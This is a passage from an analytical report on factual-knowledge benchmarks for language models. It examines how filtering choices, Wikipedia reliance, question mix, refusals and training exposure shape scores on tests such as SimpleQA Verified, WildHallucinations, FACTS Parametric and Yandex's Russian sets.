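Haas and colleagues counted the same reliance on encyclopedias as a strength of SimpleQA Verified, their cleaned-up selection of 1,000 questions from the original. They found many established encyclopedias among the websites its links lead to most often, and took this as a sign of "credible and varied sources". "Credible" is fair, because a grader needs answers that somebody has checked, but "varied" doesn't follow. If most answers can be confirmed in an encyclopedia, the test is limited to what encyclopedias cover.

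At five of the nine selection steps, Haas and colleagues deliberately favoured questions that older models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) had failed. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the percentage of all questions that a model gets right with the percentage it gets right among those it tries to answer.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score | Favoured hard questions? |
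| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 | |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 | Yes |
| Remove questions with similar meaning | 2,871 | 54.4 | Yes |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 | Yes |
| Respect publishers' crawling choices | 1,855 | 55.0 | No |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 | Yes |
| Remove conflicting sources (non-numeric answers) | 1,117 | 56.1 | No |
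| Remove conflicting sources (numeric answers) | 1,073 | 56.5 | No |
| Accept a range for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 | No |
| Drop questions that older models solved | 1,000 | 55.6 | Yes |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.1 on the original test and 55.6 on the final version, which left out three quarters of the original questions. The scores are close because Haas and colleagues, as they acknowledge, made the test harder again after cleaning had made it easier. The steps that ignored difficulty raised the score by 5.0 points in total, mostly by removing bad questions and accepting near-correct numbers, and the steps that favoured hard questions lowered it by 4.5. The similarity of the two scores is therefore not evidence that the mix of questions makes no difference.

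The last step removed 73 questions that the older models had answered correctly. If Gemini 2.5 Pro would also have answered all 73 correctly, removing them would by itself lower a score of 58.4 to about 55.4.

A stable average can also hide changes for individual models. Claude Opus 4 scored 4.0 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on the original, while DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, scored 1.4 points higher. This turned Claude's slight lead into a 5-point deficit. The mix of questions and the selection for difficulty may both have contributed, since one of the three models Haas and colleagues used to select difficult questions was an earlier Claude.

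Filtering SimpleQA can't add kinds of questions it never had. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test, reports in *SimpleQA Verified* that the balancing step cut the share of dates from 33% to 22% and raised the share of places from 10% to 15%. But the new version still includes questions about the longitude of Lilongwe and the number of games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in 2017–18. Comparing the two versions can't show how a model would do on questions such as what people in Lilongwe eat for breakfast.

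Research on another test, cited by Zahra and colleagues, suggests that the mix of questions matters. It found that 28% of the questions in Global MMLU, a multilingual version of a widely used set of exam questions, required culturally sensitive knowledge, and that models' rankings changed when researchers looked at those questions separately.

### Respecting publishers' choices

The fourth step removed 809 questions, or 30.4% of those remaining. Websites can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies not to collect their pages for training, and Haas and colleagues dropped questions whose links led to publishers that had set such limits for Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. They reasoned that an obscure fact may appear on only a few sites, so a model might lack it only because its developer respected those sites' limits.

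This could well increase the share of freely licensed sources such as Wikipedia, because it removes a question that rests on two newspapers with such limits but keeps one that rests on Wikipedia and an open government page. However, every SimpleQA question has links to at least two websites, and Haas and colleagues don't say whether one restricted link was enough to remove a question. If it was, many questions with a Wikipedia link would also have been removed because of their second source. The first step also tends to lower Wikipedia's share, since it allows each Wikipedia page to support only one question.

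Haas and colleagues don't give the share of encyclopedias before and after the step, so its net effect is unknown. Both sets of questions are public, so someone could find out by counting for an afternoon. The step certainly tied the test more closely to websites that let AI companies read them.

Removing the questions with restricted sources had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, which went from 54.4 to 55.0, well within the noise for a test of this size. This was the only large change Haas and colleagues made to the question set without regard to difficulty or errors. For this model, then, the removed questions were about as hard as the others, which is modest evidence that the choice of publisher matters little as long as the facts are of the same general kind.

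### Scores since 2025

Models have improved a lot on these questions. On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-4o got 34% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 55%. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025, and a table of collected results on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 77.3%. The same table lists Qwen3 Max at 67.5%, but Epoch AI suspects that the test was in Qwen3-Max-Instruct's training data. Newer models have results on a different test of factual recall, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, where Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with 79% correct.

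Comparisons between companies need more care because models differ in how often they guess. Epoch AI found that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the SimpleQA Verified questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI therefore began telling models that there was no penalty for a wrong answer, and it retired the scores measured without this instruction. Among the retested models, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. The older scores thus understate the knowledge of models that often declined, possibly by a wide margin. In the 2025 results, for example, Claude Opus 4 answered only 19% of the questions correctly, but it attempted just over a third of them.

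Haas and colleagues report almost perfect scores for models with access to tools such as search, as one would expect, since every answer had to be on the web.

### Thirty popular tests

SimpleQA is a single, unusual test. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) covers 30 tests. These are the 20 most cited question-answering and reading tests that were still in active use, plus the ten others that appeared most often in the reports on 40 leading or popular models. The list, which includes SQuAD and Natural Questions, was drawn up in September 2024, a month before OpenAI released SimpleQA.

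The study first examined the 30 papers that introduced these tests. For each paper, Kraft and one of 12 outside annotators independently coded the answers to a fixed questionnaire. Their agreement averaged 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so this part of the study is better supported than the SimpleQA audit's scores.

People did some of the writing or labelling of questions for 29 of the tests, but 17 papers give no information about these people's backgrounds, and none gives their age, gender or ethnicity. Four papers name a country or region, which is always the United States, Canada or North America. All but one of the tests are in English only. None of the 30 teams set out to represent different groups of people better, though many papers mention diversity of topics or vocabulary. Three papers point out social bias in their own data.

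Kraft and colleagues then matched the people and places in the questions and answers of 20 of the tests to Wikidata entries, and looked up each person's gender, occupation and religion and each place's location. All the tests built on Wikipedia had far more men than women. Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 tests with enough data. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that began as Google searches, 56% of the named locations were in the United States and 9% in the United Kingdom. In StrategyQA, for which crowdworkers wrote questions inspired by Wikipedia articles, the figures were 31% and 15%.

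These results are most reliable for tests like Natural Questions, which come with links to Wikipedia articles. For tests without such links, Kraft and colleagues used software to guess which Wikidata entry each name referred to. The software matched names in GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, to 480 real people, and the most common occupations among the men included several kinds of athlete. The characters in school maths problems are mostly invented, so many of these athletes are probably wrong matches.

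The method also misses people and places that have no Wikidata entry, which is where one would look for local knowledge. It doesn't separate the effect of the test-makers' choices from the effect of Wikipedia's shortage of women's biographies. Similarly, BoolQ's American slant could come partly from the people who typed the searches.

One of the study's simplest counts, of gendered words in CommonsenseQA, avoids all of these problems. The test covers everyday reasoning, mostly about unnamed people. Kraft and colleagues found 179 questions with "he", "man" or "his" and 49 with "she", "woman", "her" or "hers". In one example a man works on a sculpture, and in another a woman finishes washing clothes. Missing biographies don't explain the gap, because the writers could have used either pronoun. A test built without Wikipedia could therefore still be mostly about men.

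## Tests built from what people ask language models

Whether a question set is skewed depends on what it is compared with. The gender counts can be compared with the population, which is about half women, but there is no similar standard for what share of SimpleQA's questions should be about dates and awards. For most people who look up a model's score, the best substitute is probably the questions that they and others actually ask. Search logs and samples of chatbot conversations give some idea of those questions, and a few teams have built tests from these records.

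### Search queries that passed a Wikipedia filter

The questions in Natural Questions are all queries that people typed into Google, but they aren't a random sample. Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept only queries that had at least eight words, had a Wikipedia page among Google's top five results, and came from several users within a short period.

The rule about several users removes questions that very few people would ask, which probably include most questions about a single small town. The Wikipedia rule removes queries for which Google preferred shops, forums, maps or recipe sites. A query about when the municipal pool in Sonsón opens on Sundays would probably fail both rules. The published set contains only the queries that passed, so readers can't use it to work out what share of all searches Wikipedia could have answered.

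Many of the surviving queries had no answer on the page either. Annotators found a passage that answered the query for only 49% of them. This doesn't prove that Wikipedia lacked the other answers, since each annotator read a single page and the fact may have been in another article. But a closed-book test made from Natural Questions can use even fewer, because only 36% of the queries have a short answer to grade against. The questions that remain are real, but they are also the ones that Wikipedia handles best. (The Wikipedia requirement in the FACTS memory test has a similar effect.)

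Keeping only the questions that Wikipedia can answer probably discards a larger share of what people want to know in languages with small Wikipedias. *TyDi QA-WANA* (2025) is a set of 28,197 questions in languages of West Asia and North Africa, for which annotators looked for the answer in a Wikipedia article. In many of the language varieties, most annotators found no answer for a high share of the questions. *TyDi QA-WANA* attributes this mainly to the small size of the Wikipedias. With fewer articles to choose from, a question is more likely to be paired with an irrelevant one, and shorter articles are less likely to contain the answer.

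### What people ask chatbots

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI and academic co-authors, is the largest public study of chatbot use. It sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 and used language models to sort one message from each by topic, so that no person read them. Nearly 80% of the messages fell into three groups: practical guidance, seeking information and writing.

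Chatterji and colleagues count a request as seeking information if the answer should be the same for every user, and as practical guidance if the answer depends on who is asking. A runner seeks information when she asks for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times, and guidance when she asks for a training plan that suits her fitness. Only the first request could become a question in a test like SimpleQA, and the question's writer would have to name the year because the organisers sometimes change the times.

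Seeking information grew from 14% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to 24% in July 2025, while practical guidance stayed at about 29%, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that writing fell from 36% to 24%. Total messages rose from 451 million to 2.6 billion a day over roughly the same year. By these figures, information requests rose from around 60 million to around 630 million a day.

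About a quarter of ChatGPT messages partly resemble the questions in a Wikipedia-grounded test set. Chatterji and colleagues give people, current events, products and recipes as examples of what users look up. Wikipedia covers people well. It also covers current events, but many test-makers discard questions whose answers may soon change. Someone who asks about a product may want today's price, which Wikipedia generally doesn't give, and its article on a dish usually describes the dish without including a recipe.

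Some of the remaining three quarters of messages also draw on encyclopedic knowledge. About 10% of all messages ask for tutoring or teaching, which is part of practical guidance, and explaining the causes of the First World War requires knowing when it began. A test of recorded facts covers something these users need, but it doesn't show whether the explanation is good or whether the training plan would injure the runner.

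These shares also depend on the chatbot. Programming accounts for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, but Chatterji and colleagues cite an earlier study in which it made up 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. Their own sample leaves out business and education accounts, people under 18, people who weren't logged in and anyone who had opted out of sharing messages for training.

The user base has kept growing since then. In a February 2026 survey, about half of American adults said they use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024 (Pew Research Center, *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026). The growth is approximate because the question's wording changed between the two surveys. The survey figure doesn't show what people ask, but the growth is a reason not to treat the 2025 topic shares as permanent.

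### Names from real conversations

These usage figures don't show how often Wikipedia has a page on what users mention. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) checked this directly in *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, using models that are now old. They began with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that ChatGPT users had agreed to share. They used GPT-3.5 to pick out proper names from the English messages, and GPT-4o to check the names and remove any with more than one meaning. They then searched Google for each name and saved the usable pages among the first ten results.

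This left 7,917 names (the abstract gives 7,919), with about six web pages each. They range from Nigeria, the Vietnam War and Crohn's disease to Jeyam Driving School, the Dentaverse podcast and a beer called Lunatic Fridge IPA. For 52% of the names, none of the saved pages came from Wikipedia.

The top-five rule in Natural Questions would therefore have removed about half of these names or more. This roughly indicates how much a Wikipedia filter can cut, although a bare name differs from an eight-word query.

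Zhao and colleagues take the 52% of names without a Wikipedia page as evidence that users often want information that Wikipedia doesn't have. This may overstate how often they want it, because a name can appear in a message without being the subject of a question. Someone who pastes in a program that mentions AHKCvJoyInterface, for example, probably wants the program fixed. The figure also counts each name once, however often it came up. Famous names presumably come up more often, so the share of mentions without a Wikipedia page is likely to be lower.

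The 52% figure is also subject to errors in both directions. Some names may have a Wikipedia page that Google ranked below tenth place, which would make the figure too high. But Zhao and colleagues also dropped every name for which they found no usable web page, and hardly any of those can have had a Wikipedia article, so leaving them out makes the figure too low. Half is a fair rough estimate for distinct names, but the second digit of 52% is not reliable.

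WildHallucinations covers named things well beyond those in Wikipedia, but things without a Wikipedia page aren't necessarily everyday knowledge. Every name in the set is documented on at least one web page, and many belong to companies, products and software. The method needs a proper name, so a message asking how long to soak chickpeas adds nothing to the test. As a result, WildHallucinations tests little knowledge of habits, prices or household practice.

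### Lower accuracy without a Wikipedia page

Zhao and colleagues asked 15 models to write a paragraph on what they knew about each name. Software split each reply into claims, usually 20 to 45, and checked every claim against the saved web pages. The team reported two scores. The ordinary score is the average percentage of claims that the pages support, leaving out replies in which the model declined to answer. The strict score gives a reply 1 if every claim is right, and 0 if any claim is wrong or the model declines.

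On the 5,891 names that none of the five leading models declined, GPT-4o scored 95.1% on the ordinary measure and 39.7% on the strict one. A model that makes 27 claims per reply and gets 95.1% of them right would write a faultless reply about 26% of the time if its errors fell at random. GPT-4o's 39.7% is higher, so its errors must have been concentrated in some of the replies.

Zhao and colleagues tested eight of the models on names with and without Wikipedia pages. All eight had clearly lower strict scores on the names without pages, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had the largest drops.

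The abstract describes this as models hallucinating more, or making more false or unsupported claims. The strict score alone isn't enough to show that, because it counts "I don't know" the same as an invented answer. Claude 3 Haiku declined to answer for 27% of all names, so caution could explain a good part of its drop. But GPT-3.5 declined only 3% and GPT-4o only 5%, and their scores dropped the most, so wrong claims probably explain much of their drops.

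It's harder to say how much the missing Wikipedia page contributes to the difficulty. Names without pages are generally more obscure, and models without search also did worse on rare names in a separate comparison. An obscure driving school would be a hard subject even if it had a Wikipedia article. The cause matters to anyone who hopes to fix the problem by writing more articles, but it hardly matters for judging a test, since a test limited to names with pages leaves out the harder names either way.

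Command R and Command R+, two models from the company Cohere that could search the web, also did worse on names without Wikipedia pages, so gaps in what the models memorised can't fully explain their results. The web pages on obscure names may be worse, which would make the models' answers less accurate and could also make the grading less accurate. If a model states a true fact about a small podcast and none of the saved pages includes that fact, the software marks the statement as unsupported.

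The grading makes many mistakes of this sort. Zhao and colleagues reviewed every claim that the software had marked as unsupported in three models' replies about 50 names. In between 19% and 27% of those claims, the model had not made a real mistake. In a similar check on the Cohere models, the software had rejected the claim that the Canon EOS R3 camera has a touch screen with 4.2 million dots, although the saved page gave the number as 4,200,000. The error rates were similar across models, so comparisons between models should mostly still be valid. But the review didn't separate names with Wikipedia pages from names without them, and thin sources could exaggerate the gap between those two groups.

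The set is also English-only and comes from users of one chatbot who were willing to share their conversations. The 2024 results suggest that models of that generation wrote fewer fully correct descriptions of things outside Wikipedia, though part of the measured difference may come from the grader. Newer models have more than doubled GPT-4o's score on SimpleQA Verified, so the gap could be a different size today.

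### How the mix of questions changes a score

A model's overall accuracy depends on how well it does on each kind of question and on how many questions of each kind there are:

overall accuracy = (share of kind 1 × accuracy on kind 1) + (share of kind 2 × accuracy on kind 2) + …

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly when the subject has a Wikipedia page and 40% when it doesn't. Model B gets 72% and 60%. The table gives their overall scores for different mixes of the two kinds of question.

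| Questions whose subject has a Wikipedia page | Model A (invented) | Model B (invented) | Leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 80.0 | 72.0 | A |
| 80% | 72.0 | 69.6 | A |
| 71% | about 68.6 | about 68.6 | Neither |
| 48% | 59.2 | 65.8 | B |

Model A leads by 8 points on a test that uses only subjects with Wikipedia pages. If 52% of the subjects lack pages, as in WildHallucinations, B leads by 6.6. The models tie when about 71% of the questions are about subjects with pages, so it matters whether the 52% figure holds for actual requests. If only a fifth of requests concerned subjects without pages, A would still be the better choice.

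Under this formula, the Wikipedia-only score exceeds the overall score by the share of questions without Wikipedia pages multiplied by the drop in accuracy on them. This skew is 20.8 points for A (0.52 × 40) and 6.2 points for B (0.52 × 12). There is no skew if the model is equally accurate on both kinds of question, and little if people rarely ask questions without pages.

The rankings can reverse only if the model that trails on Wikipedia subjects leads on the others. If A were ahead on both kinds, changing the mix would change only its margin over B. In WildHallucinations, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 had the best strict scores on the full set of names and also the largest drops on names without Wikipedia pages. By the formula, a Wikipedia-only version would have kept them ahead of the other models in that comparison, with a larger lead.

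Refusals can also change a ranking, because they affect which questions count towards a model's score. On the ordinary score, which ignores refusals, Claude 3 Haiku beat GPT-4o by 93.4 to 92.3, but Haiku had declined more than a quarter of the names. On the 5,891 names that these two models and the three others near the top all answered, GPT-4o led by 95.1 to 93.7.

### Two Russian tests from Yandex

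Yandex has drawn test questions from encyclopedias, searches and requests to an assistant. In September 2026 it released two Russian tests, WikiWebFacts and HardMultiQA, along with a new model, according to Открытые системы's *Яндекс разместил в открытом доступе свою новую ИИ-модель* (2026).

WikiWebFacts has one part built from encyclopedia articles, which produced the jalapeño question, and another built from search queries. For the search part, Yandex picked anonymised queries that seemed likely to have a short factual answer, turned them into proper questions and had people review them. The query "how many genders in Latin" became a question about the grammatical genders of Latin nouns (three). Another question asks which character in Turgenev's *Fathers and Sons* believes one can't live without principles (Pavel Petrovich Kirsanov).

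Yandex says the search queries add everyday information needs to the encyclopedic questions. Some may, but both of these examples are about things an encyclopedia would cover. Unlike Natural Questions, Yandex didn't require a Wikipedia page, but it did require a short factual answer, which also favours encyclopedic questions.

HardMultiQA moves further from the encyclopedia by taking its topics from anonymised messages to Yandex's assistant, Alice AI. Yandex made the test because encyclopedic knowledge doesn't fully match what people discuss with language models, and because search queries are shorter than requests to an assistant and often call for different answers. Many of the messages had no clear criterion for a correct answer, so editors worked out what knowledge each one involved and wrote a new question about it.

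| What the user wrote | What the test asks |
| --- | --- |
| Why are capybaras so large? | Put four rodents of the cavy family in order of size |
| A request for four pages of recommendations on specifications for nut paste | Find the error in a description of urbech, a nut paste |
| Gamification in teaching English | What PBL stands for in educational gamification |

HardMultiQA samples the topics people bring to an assistant much better than it samples what they want done with them. Its subjects come from users, and nut paste is a very different subject from Colombian municipalities. But the person who asked for four pages of recommendations wanted practical guidance and a piece of writing, and the test-maker turned that request into a factual question about ingredients. Any test that needs a clear reference answer has to make a similar change.

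Yandex ran six models on both tests and on TriviaQA, a set of English trivia questions from 2017. All six were base models, which haven't yet been trained as assistants, and each prompt included five worked examples.

| Model | WikiWebFacts | HardMultiQA | TriviaQA (English) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yandex AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 86.5 | 67.9 | 79.0 |
| Yandex Alice AI LLM 235B | 86.2 | 65.9 | 84.0 |
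| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.2 | 65.4 | 89.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 72.8 | 54.5 | 89.8 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 70.2 | 48.6 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 62.4 | 47.2 | 71.4 |

Yandex's new model scores 18.6 points lower on HardMultiQA than on WikiWebFacts, and the other models score between 15 and 22 points lower. Editors tried HardMultiQA's questions on existing models and could make a question harder if every model got it right. The test also includes lists and multiple-choice questions with an unknown number of correct options, which are harder to get fully right than a single name. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the lower scores to the source of the topics.

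The order of the models is more informative than their scores, because a harder test lowers every model's score. All six models rank in the same order on the two Russian tests, even though one relies heavily on encyclopedias and searches and the other takes its topics from real requests. Some of the differences are tiny, such as the half point between second and third place on HardMultiQA, but the overall agreement is clear.

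Nemotron ranks first on TriviaQA and Yandex's new model fifth. Most of the change in ranking from the Russian tests involves Yandex's two models. The other four stay in the same order, except that Nemotron leads DeepSeek by 0.4 points after trailing it by more than 10 on both of those tests. Russian-language knowledge made a bigger difference to these comparisons than whether the topics came from an encyclopedia or a chat. Yandex wrote both Russian tests and used factual scores to decide how to train its models, so its models' lead on those tests is less trustworthy than the order of the other four.

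Separate scores for the encyclopedia and search parts of WikiWebFacts would have allowed a cleaner comparison, because the two parts are similar in format and difficulty. Yandex's technical report gives separate scores only for the encyclopedia part, and only for four trial models that Yandex trained to compare data and designs. From the first trial model to the last, the score on that part rose from 76.5 to 81.3, while the HardMultiQA score rose from 51.2 to 60.0. HardMultiQA had more room to improve and gained nearly twice as many points, but wrong answers fell by similar proportions, 20% on the encyclopedia questions and 18% on HardMultiQA. At least within this family of models, scores on encyclopedic facts and on the broader test improved together.

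This agreement does not hold for specialist questions. For another set, ExpertFactsQA, Yandex collected medical and legal requests to Alice AI, had several models answer them, and asked doctors and lawyers to write questions based on the models' mistakes. Nemotron beat Qwen by 10.4 points on WikiWebFacts, but Qwen beat Nemotron by 59.0 to 42.3 on the medical questions and by 27.9 to 24.3 on the legal ones.

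With these scores, Qwen would overtake Nemotron on a mix of WikiWebFacts and medical questions once the medical share passed about 38%. Few people ask medical questions that often, and a test built around models' mistakes may suit some models better than others. But Qwen and Nemotron are real models, unlike A and B, and a hospital that chose between them by their scores on encyclopedic facts would probably pick the one that is worse at answering medical questions in Russian.

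## Training exposure and what models know best

WildHallucinations left open whether Wikipedia itself helps models with the subjects it covers. It probably helps at least somewhat, because most developers are thought to train their models on Wikipedia, some have repeated it several times during training, and its facts also appear on many other websites.

### Wikipedia's share of the training text

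Developers count training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens and drew 3% of them from English Wikipedia. Wikipedia made up only about 0.6% of the text OpenAI had collected, but its share rose because training went through it 3.4 times, more often than any other source, and used less than half of the web text. OpenAI considered Wikipedia better than the average web page and accepted that the model might memorise some of it too closely.

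Recent open models use Wikipedia more sparingly. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that publishes its training data. Wikipedia and its textbook sister site, Wikibooks, supply 2.5 billion of the 5.9 trillion tokens in the main training mix, or 0.04%. That share is 75 times smaller than GPT-3's, but mostly because the total has grown about twentyfold. GPT-3 processed roughly 10 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and Olmo 3 about a quarter of that. (The two teams divide words into tokens differently, so the comparison is approximate.)

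Olmo 3 makes less than one full pass through the encyclopedia and textbook pages that its team prepared. Its training mix has text from 4.24 million of the 6.67 million pages, leaving out more than a third. *SwaFlow* (2026) calculates that 2 trillion tokens of training on the same mix would cover about 30% of its Wikipedia text. The previous generation, OLMo 2, made between 1 and 1.5 passes through its whole mix, depending on model size, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026).

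Apertus, a multilingual Swiss model, has a cleaned copy of Wikipedia in the data for the last of its five training stages. *Apertus* (2025) lists the copy at 33 billion tokens, about 2% of that stage if training used them all.

These figures cover only the copy of Wikipedia that a team adds on purpose. Kaffee and Johnson point out in *Evaluations Using Wikipedia without Data Contamination* that Wikipedia is also a substantial part of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that makes up 76% of Olmo 3's mix. Other sites also copy Wikipedia's articles. The Olmo 3 team cut the number of its web pages by three quarters by removing exact and near copies, so probably not many duplicates of Wikipedia articles survived. But a newspaper profile that gives the same birth date in its own words would have survived.

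More recently, Wikipedia has also entered training through synthetic text, which a language model writes from source articles. In a later stage of Olmo 3's training, 3 billion of the 100 billion tokens are questions and answers made from Wikipedia passages, which is more than the plain Wikipedia text in the main mix. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) cites a more extreme case, a public training set called SYNTH with almost 80 million texts generated from 58,698 Wikipedia and Wikibooks articles. That is about 1,360 texts, or 700,000 words, per article. Training on SYNTH could expose a model to the same fact in hundreds of different wordings, but only if the fact comes from the 1% or so of articles that SYNTH uses.

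Wikipedia has also influenced which other pages get into training. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) describes a training set in which almost two thirds of the text came from web pages "filtered to match the style of Wikipedia". Such a filter presumably favours reference pages over forum chat, and so institutional knowledge over everyday knowledge. At least one developer has moved away from this approach, training the quality filter for Olmo 3 on examples of good text that included plain-language explanations on Reddit and conversations with chatbots.

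All the recent figures come from open models. Most developers disclose little more than a total token count, as Droste and colleagues complain, so Wikipedia's share of the training data for the leading commercial models can only be guessed.

### More documents, better answers

The best-known study of exposure, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022), tested whether models answer a question more accurately when more of their training documents are relevant to it. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, the team's software counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The team did this for Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the English trivia set that Yandex also used. Finding the names in 2.1 terabytes of training text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

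BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), got 25% of TriviaQA questions right when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% right when there were about 10,000. Other models showed the same pattern.

The counts are rough. The researchers read a sample of 300 of these documents and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Such errors make a trend less clear, but they are unlikely to create one this steep.

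Annotators who could read the relevant Wikipedia page did best on the questions with the fewest documents. This is evidence against a more serious worry, that questions about rare facts are harder in themselves.

Kandpal and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then took 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band, deleted every relevant document, which removed about 30% of C4, and trained the model again from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on questions with few, because the first model had already failed most of those. This is good evidence that exposure causes recall, at least in a small model.

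The deleted documents came from all over the web, so the result isn't evidence about Wikipedia in particular. Separating Wikipedia's contribution would be difficult because facts that appear often in Wikipedia also appear often elsewhere. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the TriviaQA questions by how many relevant documents each had in Wikipedia and in four large training sets. The Wikipedia ranking had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.91 with the other four, where 1 would mean an identical order.

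PopQA uses monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page as a sign of how much the web discusses it, which is easier than counting documents. *When Not to Trust Language Models* reports that GPT-3 correctly answered 35% of all the questions but only 19% of those about the 4,000 least popular subjects. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, since models tended to say red when asked for the colour of something, and a person's name often suggests their country.

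Since popularity is measured by Wikipedia page views, even the obscure subjects presumably had Wikipedia pages. So having a page does little to help a model learn about a subject that few others write about.

Larger models did only slightly better on the obscure subjects. Models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters answered 15% and 16% of these questions correctly, and GPT-3 answered 19%. Extrapolating from BLOOM models of different sizes, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a competitive score on rare facts might take a quadrillion parameters, almost 6,000 times as many as the largest BLOOM has.

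That forecast now looks too pessimistic. By the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro could answer three quarters of the questions in the FACTS memory test, whose makers deliberately picked less popular topics. The questions are different, so this isn't a direct test of the forecast, but it is hard to believe Gemini has anything like a quadrillion parameters.

The Olmo 3 results allow a cleaner comparison of model sizes, because two models were trained on the same data mix. On Natural Questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.6 and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 49.0, even though the larger model's training ended a little earlier and so included slightly less text. Exposure matters, but models of different sizes retain very different amounts from similar exposure.

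### The charge of circularity

In a 2024 workshop paper, Lucie-Aimée Kaffee of Hugging Face and Isaac Johnson of the Wikimedia Foundation argue that it's circular to train a model on Wikipedia and then use Wikipedia to judge it, a problem they think undermines many tests. If a test contains data the model was trained on, they write, "the evaluation is not meaningful". They add that outsiders can't check for this when a developer keeps its training data secret.

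As a remedy, Kaffee and Johnson propose building tests from good articles that editors wrote after a model's knowledge cutoff. They also propose testing models on tasks that Wikipedia's editors do, such as spotting contradictions between articles or arguing over whether to delete an article. Editors leave a public record of these decisions, so test-makers could get reference answers without hiring annotators.

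The charge is clearly right for some tests. The GPT-3 team skipped four standard tests that ask a model to predict the next word in Wikipedia text, because all of that text was in the training data. A good score would have shown only that the model had seen the pages before. The team still reported GPT-3's closed-book scores on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, because closed-book tests are meant to measure memory.

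The charge is also reasonable when the test's own questions and answers leak into training, since a model can then memorise the answers. Developers can look for this, and the Olmo 3 team filtered test material out of its later training stage. Such filtering removes the question but leaves the Wikipedia article that contains the answer.

The proposed remedies suit other kinds of test better. A model without search can't know about events after its cutoff, so a closed-book test on new events would mostly measure the date of its training data. New articles are a fair test of whether a model with search can find and read information. Judging an edit is also a useful skill, but it has little to do with recalling facts such as the founding date of Sonsón.

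### How FACTS Parametric uses the overlap

Cheng and colleagues treat the overlap with training as an advantage in FACTS Parametric, the FACTS memory test. They assume that models have seen Wikipedia, so they can count a wrong answer as a failure of recall.

The team started with questions that reflect the interests of many users and chose the least frequent topics among them to keep the test from being too easy. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each question using search, and the team kept a question only if the search results included a Wikipedia page that supported the answer. Then five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, tried the questions without search, and the team removed every question that any of the five got right. Three people checked each remaining question and answer against the web. The team removed the question if they couldn't find a Wikipedia page that confirmed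 the answer.

This left 2,104 questions. Half are private so developers can't train on them. The table gives some scores from December 2025, which predate all of today's leading models.

| Model | Correct | Declined to answer | Correct when it answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 1.9% | 64.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 58.2% |
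| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6% | 5.1% | 32.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.3% | 45.1% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 49.6% |

If training on Wikipedia gave the answers away, these scores would all be close to 100%. Google's two Gemini 2.5 models presumably learned from much the same sources, yet Pro got twice as many questions right as Flash. The test evidently measures something besides exposure, and recall is the obvious candidate. (GPT-5 mini's low score is partly caution, since it declined two thirds of the questions.)

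The assumption that a model saw the fact in training is weak. Olmo 3's main training mix left out more than a third of the prepared Wikipedia and Wikibooks pages, and the team's copy of Wikipedia was from March 2023, 21 months older than its newest web pages. Some teams also keep only the running text of each page, which removes the boxes beside articles. Wikipedia usually puts numbers such as the boiling point of triphosgene, the subject of one FACTS question, in those boxes. A model may still have seen the fact somewhere else, but some misses will occur because it never did. Outsiders can't tell how many if the training mix is unpublished.

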